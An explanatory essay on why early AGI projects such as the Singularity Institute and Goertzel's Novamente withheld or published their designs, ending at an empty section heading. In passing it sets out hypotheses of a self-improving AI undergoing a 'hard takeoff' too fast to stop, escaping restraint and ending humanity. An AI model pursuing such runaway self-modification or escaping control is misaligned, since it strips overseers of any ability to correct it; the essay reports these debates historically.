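# Publication and secrecy in AGI research: why designs are withheld and what it costs to write them up

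## What an AGI project can publish or withhold

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that can do most kinds of intellectual work that people can do. Whether anyone has built one yet depends on the definition. Around 2000, a few small groups were trying to build AGI when most AI researchers had given up on that goal. Today some of the largest technology companies are pursuing it. All of these groups and companies have had to decide how much of their work to make public. Some have published papers and programs, while others have said they have a promising design but declined to describe it.

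The decision to publish or withhold a design affects people other than the developer. Publishing it can help a rival or a criminal, but if the developer withholds it, outsiders cannot check whether it would work or whether the result would be safe.

### The terms

General AI contrasts with narrow AI, programs that do one job, such as playing chess or diagnosing diseases. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the first book on the subject, wanted an AGI to have not only breadth but also some understanding and control of itself, and the ability to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* requires only skill at intellectual tasks across at least the human range. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, some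 prominent computer scientists hold that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, are already AGI. A developer's claim to have a design for AGI is therefore not very definite by itself, and outsiders need some detail even to know what it means.

Seed AI is an older idea about how a small project might reach AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who later founded the Singularity Institute, claimed to have invented the term. In a mailing-list message, *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) described an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. The AI makes itself more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it either exhausts the available hardware or is clever enough to invent better hardware. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a community site about reasoning and AI,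 adds that the first version would probably have very little intelligence. Anyone who believes this has an unusual reason to be cautious about publishing, because a short description of a modest program might be all that a stranger needs to build AGI.

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied it to any system that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however much more capable the system might be. He used the term for the system's behaviour and left open what mechanism would produce it. The institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines it more plainly as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. Researchers have since replaced the phrase with "AI alignment", a change that LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*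 dates to around 2015.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Capability research is work on making AI systems more able, whatever people use them for. The two overlap, so a project can't easily publish one and withhold the other. Yudkowsky divided the problem of Friendly AI into getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, getting it to learn what Friendliness is, and getting it to want to learn. He thought only the last was unique to Friendly AI. The other two resembled the ordinary process of acquiring and correcting skills and beliefs, so solving them well would probably make an AI more capable at other things too.

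### The layers of a project

An AGI project can be open about some things and closed about others, though people often talk as if it had to be one or the other. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, is mostly about whether openness is good for the world in the long run. It calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions" and treats source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. A somewhat finer division is useful for AGI projects.

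| Layer | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The fact that someone is trying to build AGI | Ask questions, or start a rival project |
| Goals | What the system is for and who will control it | Object to the aim |
| Theory | An account of intelligence and of why the approach should work | Argue with the reasoning |
| Architecture | The system's parts and how they connect | Compare it with other designs and look for missing parts |
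| Algorithms | The exact procedure that each part follows | Write a new version, or work out where it would fail |
| Code | The program itself | Run it, find bugs, change it |
| Data | The material from which the system learns | Look for gaps, or train another system |
| Trained weights | The numbers that training leaves in a neural network | Use and modify the finished system without paying to train one |
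| Test results | How well the system did, and at what | Judge progress, on the developer's word |
| Safety methods | How the developer keeps the system's behaviour within bounds | Adopt the methods, or search for ways around them |

"Design details" means what a competent outsider would need to rebuild the system: the architecture, algorithms, code and data, together with the training method.

A bakery shows how these layers can be disclosed separately. The baker puts up a sign for a new sourdough loaf and prints the ingredients on the bag. A competitor who reads the bag still doesn't know the quantities, the rising time or the oven temperature. The baker could print those as well and keep back her starter, the live culture that raises the dough. Or she could give a neighbour a jar of starter with no explanation. The neighbour could bake with it, and even alter it by feeding it different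 flour, without knowing how she bred it. Trained weights are much like that jar. A customer with a nut allergy wants to know only whether there are nuts in the kitchen. The baker can answer without giving away her recipe, but the customer has to take her word for it unless an inspector has checked.

Real projects fall at nearly every point on the list. When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest work, sometimes with the code. Even the most open of them fell well short of the extreme he imagined, a laboratory with cameras and microphones running all day. At the other extreme, some people hid even the fact that they were working on AGI. Goertzel, who helped organise the first AGI workshop in 2006, told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the event made him realise how many AI researchers kept AGI ambitions,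 and even projects, secret for fear of harming their reputations.

A missing layer also does not prove secrecy, because the layer may not exist. Goertzel and Pennachin admitted that most of the projects in their book were at an early stage of engineering and that some were still being designed. Outsiders cannot tell a developer who has no working code from one who has it and is withholding it.

### Reasons for withholding and for publishing

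Developers who keep a design back usually give one of four reasons.

The most serious reason to withhold a design is the risk of misuse. Someone might use it to do harm on purpose, or build the system less carefully than its inventor would have. Bostrom thought the decision was simple for a specialised product such as the code for an autonomous weapon, which he had heard nobody propose releasing. Basic research is a harder case because it yields general methods. A hospital and an army can use the same learning algorithm, and publishing it makes it available to both.

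A developer may also want to keep its lead, in time or capability, over the next developer. Bostrom pointed out that the originator of an idea has a short head start even after publishing it, because copying takes effort. Secrecy makes the head start longer. The developer may want the lead for profit, or for safety if it plans to spend the extra months testing its system before anyone else can finish one.

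Companies often want to protect their ownership of a design as well as their lead, but these are separate concerns. A design can be a firm's main asset, and investors who paid for it expect a return. Economists have long argued that a firm without exclusive control over its ideas will spend less on developing them. However, an owner can protect a design without keeping it completely secret, either by patenting it, which makes the invention public but reserves its use, or by showing it privately to people who sign a confidentiality agreement.

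The remaining reason, probably a very common one, is that writing takes time. An account that an outsider could understand and check takes much more work than the notes that serve the inventor. Goertzel and Pennachin's book took three years. *Re: Seed AI milestones* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a reply to Goertzel in an argument over kinds of self-modification, quotes him as saying that he could formalise the distinctions mathematically but would not do it that day: "Maybe next month!" Corrections or help from readers can make up for the time spent, but a developer has to guess beforehand whether they will.

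There are also reasons to publish, the most obvious being that others can find errors. Goertzel and Pennachin mention Eric Baum's Hayek systems, programs tested on a stacking puzzle, and report that an attempt to replicate the results succeeded only up to size five. Nobody could have discovered that limit from an announcement. How much critics can find depends on which layer of the work they see, as a dispute in 2006 showed. Bill Hibbard, author of *Super-Intelligent Machines*, had proposed in 2001 that designers hard-wire superintelligent machines to recognise expressions of human happiness and to value them. Yudkowsky attacked the proposal in a draft chapter. When Hibbard objected, Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that other researchers had made similar mistakes and that he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published his. He also complained that a proposer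 can always appeal to a "different algorithm" that escapes the problem in some unspecified way. Hibbard (2006) replied under the same heading that Yudkowsky had not shown the problem to be general. Each had a point, but they were arguing about a theory, and an exact algorithm would have given them something to test.

Publishing also helps a project attract support. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that a main aim of his public work for AGI was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. Companies also have reason to allow publication, since researchers like employers who let them publish. Bostrom supposed that the most capable young researchers have the strongest preference for such employers, because they have the most to gain from showing what they can do.

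Outsiders who can see enough of a system can judge its safety for themselves, which matters most when a developer's mistake would affect everyone. This may not require full disclosure. Bostrom favoured partial openness that would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

Publishing can also build trust in the developers themselves. When a developer's checkable claims have held up, people are more willing to believe the ones that nobody can check yet. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with praise from Goertzel and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who could vouch for the work because they had a text to read. An endorsement is weak evidence that a theory is right, but outsiders can't give even that to a project that publishes nothing.

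### When the stated reason is not the real one

A developer who withholds a design can cite whichever of the four reasons sounds best, because nothing is published in any of the four cases. The risk of misuse is a flattering reason because it presents the developer as responsible and implies that the design works, since a useless design would not be dangerous. Someone whose project has stalled therefore has a motive to call it too dangerous to describe. Lack of time is a humbler excuse, but a developer can use it indefinitely. Developers can also give flattering reasons for openness. For example, a software firm may describe giving a program away as a public service while earning its money from the consulting that users then need.

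Developers' actions are better evidence of why they withhold a design than the reasons they state, and the most useful evidence is whom they allow to see it. A developer worried about misuse can show the design to a few trustworthy experts, including those with no money to offer. One protecting a lead will refuse anyone who might compete, however trustworthy. One who treats the design as property will show it to people who sign an agreement or pay. One who merely lacks time should be willing to share rough notes or let a volunteer do the writing.

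The layers a project chooses to withhold are also evidence of its reasons. Fear of misuse explains why a developer would hold back algorithms or weights, but it rarely explains silence about the project's goals or about who will control the system. A worried developer might also reasonably hide a striking test result, since rivals could learn from it that something is feasible.

What ends the secrecy can also help explain it. If a company publishes as soon as competitors catch up, it was probably protecting its lead. If it stays silent after obtaining a patent, protecting ownership cannot be the whole explanation. When a company calls a system too dangerous to describe and then sells it to anyone, there is reason to doubt the safety explanation, although selling supervised access is less risky than handing over the weights. Letters and internal documents from the time of the decision are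 better evidence than explanations written years later. Even good evidence will often point to a mix of two or three motives.

### The mailing lists

The people in the earliest of these disputes had little money, and most had no academic post in the subject. Goertzel and his fellow organiser Bruce Klein made the 2006 workshop free so that the right people would come, and paid for it from what Goertzel called their "quite limited personal funds". University researchers also took part, and several wrote chapters for Goertzel and Pennachin's book, but the daily argument happened by email.

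The Extropians list, run by the Extropy Institute, a futurist group, dates from 1991, and Yudkowsky launched a second list, SL4, in 2000. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk and Opportunity*, names Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson among the participants, and notes that they were discussing Friendly AI there long before it reached academic publications. A separate list dealt with AGI. The audiences overlapped a good deal. In 2006, for example, Yudkowsky sent his reply to Hibbard to all three lists and a transhumanist list at once.

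A mailing list makes it easy to disclose the upper layers of a project. In an evening, a developer could announce that his project existed, explain its purpose and defend the theory behind it to some of the few people in the world who cared. Nobody refereed the messages or required them to include an algorithm. Readers often asked for more, but the developer could decline and go on arguing. As a result, the archives preserve a great deal about what these people believed and much less about what they had built.

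Four questions apply to any project of this kind, early or recent. Which layers did the developer withhold? What reason did it give, and does its conduct fit that reason? Who, if anyone, could check its claims? How did its choices affect the discussion of safety and other people's trust in the developer?

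## The Singularity Institute's published theory and unshared research, 2001 to 2013

Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI. As he grew more worried about the risks, its focus shifted to making such an AI Friendly. The Institute published a great deal, despite its reputation for keeping its research to itself. By 2013, when it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its output included a near-book-length study of Friendly AI, a long theory of intelligence and a large collection of essays. Readers still complained. Some wanted a design they could help build, while others only wanted a clear argument for the Institute's claim that other people's AGI projects were likely to end the human race. Over the years, the Institute's people gave several reasons for withholding designs,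 but most of those reasons don't explain why the argument was so hard to find.

### The theory in print

*Creating Friendly AI* reached version 1.0 on 15 June 2001, after several drafts had circulated. It runs to nearly 280 pages, including a 46-page glossary. The largest part covers goal systems, which determine what an AI tries to achieve. Yudkowsky proposed individual features, including layers of mistake detection, injunctions against certain kinds of action, and a hardware "flight recorder". He argued that programmers can't rely on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false, because such a safeguard would fail once the AI improved. He also argued that they should assume nobody can restrain it by force.

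A critic could dispute any of that, and Yudkowsky asked academics and futurists for comments. But the study did not contain enough detail to build the system, and it relied on a separate document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, for its account of how an AI would think. There was probably little code to publish, since within a month Yudkowsky was describing running code as a long way off.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gave a fuller account of intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote it as a chapter for a book that Goertzel and Pennachin published in 2007. He divided a mind into five levels: code, sensory modalities (systems such as vision), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as a few equations explain motion. He thought intelligence came from many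 specialised parts that depend on one another, so that removing one might stop the whole system from working.

Yudkowsky's five levels are still a theory rather than a design. He once pointed out that knowing a bicycle is made of atoms doesn't tell anyone which atoms to use or where to put them. He was criticising people who thought a general fact about computers or neurons explained the mind. His five levels are far more specific than that, but anyone who wanted to build them would have faced a milder form of the same problem.

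The chapter also touches on secrecy. Yudkowsky admired EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb, and found it strange that hardly any later system had reused its methods, apparently not even Lenat's next project. He guessed that this was because the source code was not open and the design was too complex for anyone to rebuild in an afternoon. People on the Extropians list had warned him about much the same thing the year before.

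### The 2001 argument over open source

In April 2001 the Institute was getting some sudden publicity. Adrian Tymes, who had built complex systems himself, told Yudkowsky to take advantage of it by putting all his information online, including notes detailed enough for someone else to build the system. Tymes called this "a practical prerequisite to actually building what you propose". He said one person could finish such a project in theory, but in practice the work would never end. He objected to Yudkowsky keeping the development specifications to himself, not to how he handled the "grand plan".

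Tymes argued that readers would speed up the work and that writing for a stranger shows the writer what is missing. Someone who keeps a design in his head can fool himself into thinking he has it organised. Tymes admitted having done this with abandoned projects of which he had nothing left to show. He also mentioned a calculator for plasma engines that he had once posted to the list. He noticed its flaws only after posting it, including an error in the equation for converting power to heat. Nobody else reported the error to him. His example is therefore good evidence for writing things up, and perhaps for expecting an audience, but it doesn't show that readers speed up the work.

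Calling public notes a "prerequisite" was too strong. Companies routinely build complex software without showing outsiders the specifications, though they do have to write specifications for their own programmers. Tymes was probably right that Yudkowsky needed notes a stranger could follow, if only for the first person he hired, but his argument that the notes had to be public was weaker. Nobody can check his further claim that there was a chance, of a few percent at best, that handling the publicity well would decide between a Friendly AI around 2005 to 2010 and an unfriendly one around 2030 or later.

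In a separate thread in July, a list member who posted as "Reason" asked why the Institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers wrote open-source software together, and whether ten or twenty part-time programmers could damage the mission. Yudkowsky answered that the Institute might well open-source some of its tools. He had once planned to open-source the AI too, but changed his mind after reading Eric S. Raymond, a programmer who wrote about how open-source projects work. He now thought AI was the wrong kind of project for open source, and gave three reasons.

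Yudkowsky said that open source works best when people already understand what they are making, as with Linux, which was not the first version of Unix. This is the strongest of his reasons, because nobody in 2001 had a working AGI to imitate. Reason replied the same day that a mostly finished top-level specification would be enough, and that any software project without one, open or closed, is pretty much doomed. Reason was right about that, but the reply only helps if the Institute had such a specification to divide among volunteers.

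Yudkowsky's next argument was that volunteers rarely join a project until it has running code that does something impressive, and an AGI might need an enormous amount of code before it did anything at all. Reason thought a half-finished tool, a demonstration, or a bare framework with gaps for others to fill would attract people. Reason may have been too optimistic, but even if Yudkowsky was right, the difficulty applies only until something runs.

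Finally, Yudkowsky thought that the early stages of an AI would need a very tightly knit team, whereas open-source programmers work in loose coordination. Reason agreed about the initial design, but said that on every project he had known, at least 80 percent of the programming time went into completing parts that had already been specified and prototyped. He suggested that the Institute define the components and how they should connect, publish that framework and see who turned up. He admitted to "comparative ignorance", having only just read the Institute's literature, but saw no reason why an AI could not be split into components. Yudkowsky's chapter of the following year suggests he would have answered that if the parts of a mind work only in combination, a volunteer could not test one part alone. However, volunteers wrote Linux even though the parts of an operating system also depend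 on one another.

All three reasons are about who should write the code. They don't justify stopping people from reading it, since a small team can publish everything it does and accept no contributions. Yudkowsky also didn't mention misuse, although Reason had asked directly about damage to the mission and *Creating Friendly AI* had said a month earlier that the future of humanity was at stake. If he already thought it was dangerous to publish an AI's code, this was an obvious place to say so.

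### An argument that readers had to assemble

By 2010 much of the discussion had moved to LessWrong, and the main complaint had shifted from the Institute's code to its central argument. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that he could not find the argument for what he called the "Scary Idea", the belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first having a provably safe design is highly likely to cause the involuntary end of the human race. He was well placed to find it, because he had held the title of Director of Research at the Institute while it helped fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and was still one of its advisers. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and he promised to correct his post if anyone sent him a link to the argument.

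He also had a personal reason to care. After he described his own AGI work on his blog, several commenters influenced by the Institute said they hoped it would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. They were asking him to abandon his career over an argument that, he said, "one basically has to construct" for oneself.

So he pieced the argument together from conversations and scattered writings. In his version, most possible minds would not be friendly to humans. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into something with no respect for them. Once an AI reaches a certain level, it may well improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it (a "hard takeoff"). Unless the AI began with a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff would probably result in one that did not respect humans' right to exist.

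Goertzel accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises. He found the claim about possible minds reasonably plausible but was much less convinced of the rest. He pointed out that human values had changed a great deal over time, which suggested that they were robust. He thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely before an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe.

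Goertzel was able to piece the argument together, so its parts must have been public. The Institute had failed to write it up in one place, and the danger of misuse doesn't excuse that, because an argument for caution doesn't help anyone build an AGI. Secrecy did affect his post in a smaller way. He wrote that GOLEM, an impractically slow design of his own, was closer to provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute's researchers had come up with, then qualified this to anything they had made public.

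*What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010), a post by a LessWrong reader, asked the Institute, or anyone else who believed the Scary Idea, for a paper setting out the reasoning that had made Friendly AI its top priority, including the probabilities and how it had arrived at them. The paper was also to compare AI with other threats to human survival, weigh the cost of slowing AI research, and say what AGI researchers should do. It was to explain why most AI scientists disagreed, as did people who knew the Institute's views well, such as Hanson and Bostrom. As models, the post offered Hanson's estimate of the chance that we live in a simulation and an assessment of asteroid defence by the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok.

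One commenter replied that the Institute published no numbers because it had only rough guesses, and publishing those would give people who had already made up their minds something to attack. The author answered that he wanted a formula with variables, so that readers could put in their own values and see the result. He wasn't asking for probabilities that could survive peer review. His request seems reasonable, and the Institute could have met it without revealing anything secret. Goertzel also supported it, although he expected the exercise to show that nobody could yet say with confidence whether AGI without a provably Friendly design would turn out well or badly. Another commenter promised to write up some calculations but was busy at the time.

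### "Security through obscurity" and "trust us"

Some of the Institute's supporters assumed it had secrets and approved of them. In a LessWrong thread from about 2010, one commenter advised someone writing a series of posts on AI to stop publicising the work and join the Institute or a similar group. The commenter supposed that such a group would share its insights only after a long probation and a commitment to stay for life. The commenter was guessing, not describing the Institute's policy, and had applied unsuccessfully to be a visiting fellow there.

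Another reader called the plan "security through obscurity", engineers' pejorative term for keeping a system safe only by hiding how it works. This reader argued that a group that hid everything would have to hope both that it was on the right track and that nobody else would find the same thing, while open discussion would at least let people concerned about Friendliness influence how others thought about AI. The supporter replied that the phrase applies when someone keeps a homemade method secret instead of adopting one that others have tested, and that nobody had a tested method for making AGI safe. The nearest precedent was the great powers' effort to restrict military science during and after the Second World War. The reply answers the charge of ignoring a better method, but methods become well tested because outsiders examine them, and the supporter had no substitute for that. A third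 reader had assumed that the Institute had not made enough progress to have anything worth keeping secret, but admitted that this was a guess based on very little.

In late 2010, people had a similar argument about AGI source code. One side said that a request to "trust us" should alarm people, and that sharing code would stop any single organisation from getting far ahead. The other side replied that anyone who could read the code could also run it, so many groups would decide separately whether the system was safe enough to launch, and the hastiest group would launch first.

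The critic of openness also listed four things that would all have to be true for sharing to protect anyone, and gave each a probability:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| AGIs never reach a point of sudden, runaway improvement | 0.4 |
| No bad organisation can take the shared code and add secret improvements | 0.2 |
| Competing AIs stay in a stable balance of power throughout | 0.05 |
| Nobody can make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable | 0.5 |

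If the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.002, or one in 500. These numbers were guesses, but they gave the defender of openness something definite to reject, which was also the aim of the request for the Institute to publish. He rejected most of the analysis, saying that he expected some organisations to keep their code secret and claimed only that open code made a corrupt monopoly less likely. The critic also proposed a compromise in which trustworthy people could study the code in a controlled place without taking it away, though even that would reveal that an AGI existed.

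### Donors and evaluators

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had a practical reason to find out what the Institute was doing, because people kept asking whether to donate to it. When co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* in 2010, he knew the subject only from two blogs and a conversation with the Institute's president, Michael Vassar.

Karnofsky (2011) then interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's fellowship programme, and several others. He said he saw few impressive achievements, such as patents, relevant publications or commercial products. The staff agreed that they needed more academic papers and were working on some. They were less sure about patents and products, because they wanted to see a Friendly AI before an unfriendly one and said that releasing knowledge of general use for building AGI "could therefore be dangerous and work directly against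 our mission". Yudkowsky had not given this reason in his 2001 answer.

Karnofsky was not persuaded. He said that if the Institute really had unique insights, it should be able to turn some of them into harmless products, such as speech recognition or translation software, which would earn it money and prestige and test its abilities. The staff disagreed but said they were still discussing it. In hindsight they had a point. A 2017 Google paper on machine translation introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, so translation was not a separate, harmless area. But if translation software was too risky to release, the Institute needed another way to show its competence, and the staff's main answers were academic papers and better affiliations.

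It isn't clear how official the staff's answer was. Someone writing on the Institute's side later said Murray had not represented its positions well, and there was a complaint that none of its leaders had seen the notes before publication. Karnofsky replied that Vassar had referred him to Murray, and that Vassar and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, had sent corrections.

In May 2011 Karnofsky talked to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the Institute's main donors, and they published the conversation with the emails that followed it (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). When Karnofsky asked whether the Institute had produced papers or tools that would help to make AI safe, Tallinn said that his knowledge of its research output was "limited". He thought its most important contribution by far was to have pointed out the problem. Karnofsky said he was struggling to find a way to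 evaluate the team. Tallinn vouched for them, saying that he was a lifelong programmer, had talked with them, and found them very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. So even a major donor was relying on his impression of the people more than on their work. The lack of products didn't bother Tallinn either. He compared the Institute to researchers looking for a cure for a terminal disease, whom nobody would ask for commercial by-products.

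For the next six weeks the two men argued by email about something the Institute had not dealt with clearly in print. Karnofsky thought the first AGI would probably work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. He illustrated this with a few lines of mock code for a program that works out what the user wants, predicts the result of each possible action, and reports the best one without carrying it out. Tallinn could then point to the prediction function as the part that worried him, because an unspecified procedure that powerful could hide all the dangers they were arguing about. They did not reach agreement, but the rough sketch had narrowed their disagreement to that function and to how people would use the program, without revealing anything dangerous.

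A commenter who was helping the Institute accepted part of the criticism. In the LessWrong discussion of *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, the commenter wrote that such organisations should publish basic documents, such as a strategic plan and a whistleblower policy, and make their case more clearly and thoroughly.

Karnofsky's full critique followed in May 2012, and a LessWrong user reposted the part about the organisation as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* (2012). Karnofsky complained that the Institute had produced enormous quantities of argument without clearly answering his three basic objections. He also thought it published little for the size of its staff, who seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training. He did not accuse it of hiding a design. The new strategic plan and monthly updates made it more transparent,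 but he still saw no clear goals to measure it against. The Institute had also lost $118,803, more than a fifth of its 2009 budget, to a theft that year. Karnofsky wanted a proper public explanation, and fear of helping a rival AGI project could not account for the lack of one.

Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, first replied in the comments on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He wrote that Karnofsky's objections were either correct or were mistakes that the Institute had never answered "in clear argumentative writing", including the argument about AI as a tool. He said the Institute was working hard to fix both. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky explained that he had not been able to run the organisation himself and had tried to be useful in other ways, such as writing his essays or setting everything else aside for a year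 to work on Friendly AI with a colleague, Marcello. Karnofsky had been asking about exactly this kind of research, but Yudkowsky mentioned it only to explain how the Institute had come to have management problems.

### Yudkowsky's explanation in 2013

Yudkowsky gave his most direct account of the secrecy in 2013, in the comments under a LessWrong post about one of MIRI's research problems. A reader who enjoyed the post said he had given MIRI five dollars to encourage more like it, and that he gathered Yudkowsky considered a lot of the research too dangerous to describe in public.

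Yudkowsky replied that there was "not 'a lot'" of unshared research. He described withholding it as an "(obvious) strategy to accumulate a long-term advantage for FAI projects over AGI projects". Friendly AI (FAI) projects, he argued, could not build that lead if they shared every line of research that was not yet imminently dangerous. As far as he knew, no knowledge at the time was imminently dangerous.

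In 2011 the staff had told Karnofsky that publishing useful knowledge could be dangerous. Yudkowsky was making a different but compatible claim, that a result may be harmless today and still be worth withholding, because a careful project with twenty such results would be ahead of a careless one. Under that rule, showing that a result is harmless isn't enough to justify publishing it, and an outsider can't tell which results the rule covers.

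One reader doubted that the strategy could work because people and information move around too easily. He wrote that a group can hide a small, specific trade secret but not a large body of knowledge that people are still developing. This is a serious objection, because a lead big enough to matter would need many researchers over many years, and each new recruit could leave and take the knowledge along. Governments have sometimes kept this kind of knowledge secret. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, the method that now protects most internet traffic, by the early 1970s and kept it secret until 1997. It still lost its lead within a few years, because American academics independently worked out the same ideas and published them. A small AGI project would be at least as exposed to independent discovery.

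Another commenter raised a problem with believing Yudkowsky about whether dangerous knowledge existed, since someone who had such knowledge might well deny it. The hero of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction talks about plausible deniability, and the commenter wondered how that applied to Yudkowsky's own statements.

A former news editor of *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programming magazine, then asked how much money MIRI would need per article to make sharing its harmless research worthwhile. Someone suggested that about $50,000 a year would hire a pretty good science writer, but doubted that readers would give $1,000 a week. Someone else pointed out that the writer would have to understand the problems already or pick them up from a quick explanation, yet be unable to do the research. Anyone who could do it, most obviously Yudkowsky, should be doing that instead of writing.

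Yudkowsky estimated that a full-time writer would cost $100,000 a year, and he wasn't sure that MIRI had the right candidate. He added, "The issue is almost never danger, it's just that writing stuff up is hard." The former editor calculated that a weekly article would have to bring in more than $2,000 in donations, which seemed unlikely. If each donor gave five dollars, that would take more than 400 donors a week. In 2011 the Institute spent about $500,000 in total and paid Yudkowsky, its best-paid employee, about $80,000, which is less than a full-time writer would have cost.

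Yudkowsky had now given two explanations in one thread for the unpublished research, that withholding it was a deliberate strategy and that it was difficult to write up. Both could be true if the strategy applied only to a few ideas about how to build AGI, while most of the research stayed unpublished because nobody had written it up. The difficulty was probably real, but money was not the only solution. MIRI could have released rough notes, which don't require a science writer, and let readers ask about whatever they didn't understand.

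By October 2013 Yudkowsky was planning something close to that. MIRI (2014) published a transcript of a strategy meeting with Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and later a co-founder of Anthropic. Yudkowsky said that his next job was to write quick descriptions of the unsolved problems in Friendly AI, and that the first draft might go on Facebook. Muehlhauser said that Paul Christiano had just given a talk at Harvard on a mathematical result from one of MIRI's workshops and was turning it into a journal article.

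Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should focus mainly on building its own Friendly AI or on producing research for everyone to use. Yudkowsky had never had much hope that MIRI could hand a random AGI project results thirty years later that would make its system safe. He thought a project would have to work with safety in mind from the beginning, though not necessarily at MIRI. On that view, publishing is useful mainly for recruiting researchers, and describing the open problems is enough to attract them. MIRI could keep the solutions private, as it did with many of them after 2018, when it made nondisclosure its default.

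## How Novamente's private design became OpenCog

Goertzel moved in the opposite direction from the Singularity Institute. In 2002, anyone who wanted to read the design of his AGI project, Novamente, had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. In 2008 he put a version of the design online, along with a good deal of code, and in 2014 he published it as a two-volume book. The Institute's critics had wanted a design they could examine, but hardly anyone on LessWrong seemed able to examine Goertzel's.

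### What Novamente was

Novamente grew out of Webmind Inc., where an AI team of up to 45 people worked on the Webmind AI Engine. In an account of the engine, Goertzel put "real AI" one to four years away, and an AI that could fully modify itself one to three years after that. He admitted these were "very gutsy claims". Webmind ran out of money and dissolved in April 2001. Goertzel and some of his colleagues then rethought the design from scratch, and a new firm, Novamente LLC, owned the code.

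Goertzel's conference paper *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, from around 2007, described how the new system worked. The system stored its knowledge as a network of small items called Atoms, each of which could stand for an object, a perception, a procedure, or a relation between other Atoms. Most Atoms had a number for how probable they were and another for how much evidence supported that figure. They also had ratings for short-term and long-term importance, which helped the system allocate its limited computing time.

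Two main learning methods worked on this network. One was probabilistic logic, which draws uncertain conclusions from uncertain facts. Suppose the system controls a virtual dog and has observed that people usually praise a dog for bringing back a ball. When someone throws a stick, the logic can conclude, with less confidence, that people will praise the dog for bringing that back too. If the dog doesn't know how to do it, the other method, evolutionary program learning, can look for a procedure. It generates many small programs, tests them, works out statistically what the best ones have in common, and generates new ones with those features. Goertzel expected intelligence to come from methods like these working closely together. When he wrote the paper, his team was teaching the unfinished system simple behaviours, such as playing fetch and tag, in a simulated world.

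Consulting paid for much of the work. *Ben Goertzel* (September 2008), a profile, lists the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the US Centers for Disease Control among Novamente's past and current clients. In 2002 the team had eight people, who divided their time between AGI and data-mining software they hoped to sell. Goertzel explained that they needed to earn a living.

### Goertzel's reasons for keeping it private

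He gave that explanation in *New Novamente team members sought* (Goertzel, 2002), a message sent to the SL4 list in February 2002. He said he had a fairly complete mathematical design in an unpublished 300-page manuscript, and that the team had built about 20 percent of the system. He believed the finished program would be a seed AI capable of starting a hard takeoff. Recruits would have to sign the nondisclosure agreement, spend a couple of months reading, and complete a small trial project before joining. He couldn't pay them, but offered shares in the company.

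Goertzel gave two reasons for not making the project open source. He thought investors would be more willing to fund it if the code stayed proprietary, and that managing an open-source project would take a lot of time his team didn't have. He added that "a sufficient infusion of dollars" could quite likely change their minds.

These reasons are clear, and his conduct fits them. Nondisclosure agreements and paying people in shares both protect property. The message doesn't mention misuse, which is odd given that he expected the program to start a hard takeoff. He may have raised it elsewhere, but someone who mainly feared misuse would hardly have offered to open the project for money. He and his colleague Joel Pitt later wrote about safety and open source in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), where they argued for openness.

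Because the design was secret, readers could not check his claim to the list that Novamente was considerably further along than the projects of Yudkowsky, Peter Voss and Shane Legg. He also said that nobody outside the project, not even people who had worked on Webmind, knew enough to assess the design. He conceded that only success or failure would settle whether Novamente was going in the right direction.

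However, people who wanted to join probably faced bigger obstacles than the agreement. Several had tried in the previous year, and Goertzel counted only one as having partly succeeded. He blamed the difficulty of the concepts, the lack of pay, and a team that had worked together so long that newcomers found it hard to join.

### What outsiders could see before 2008

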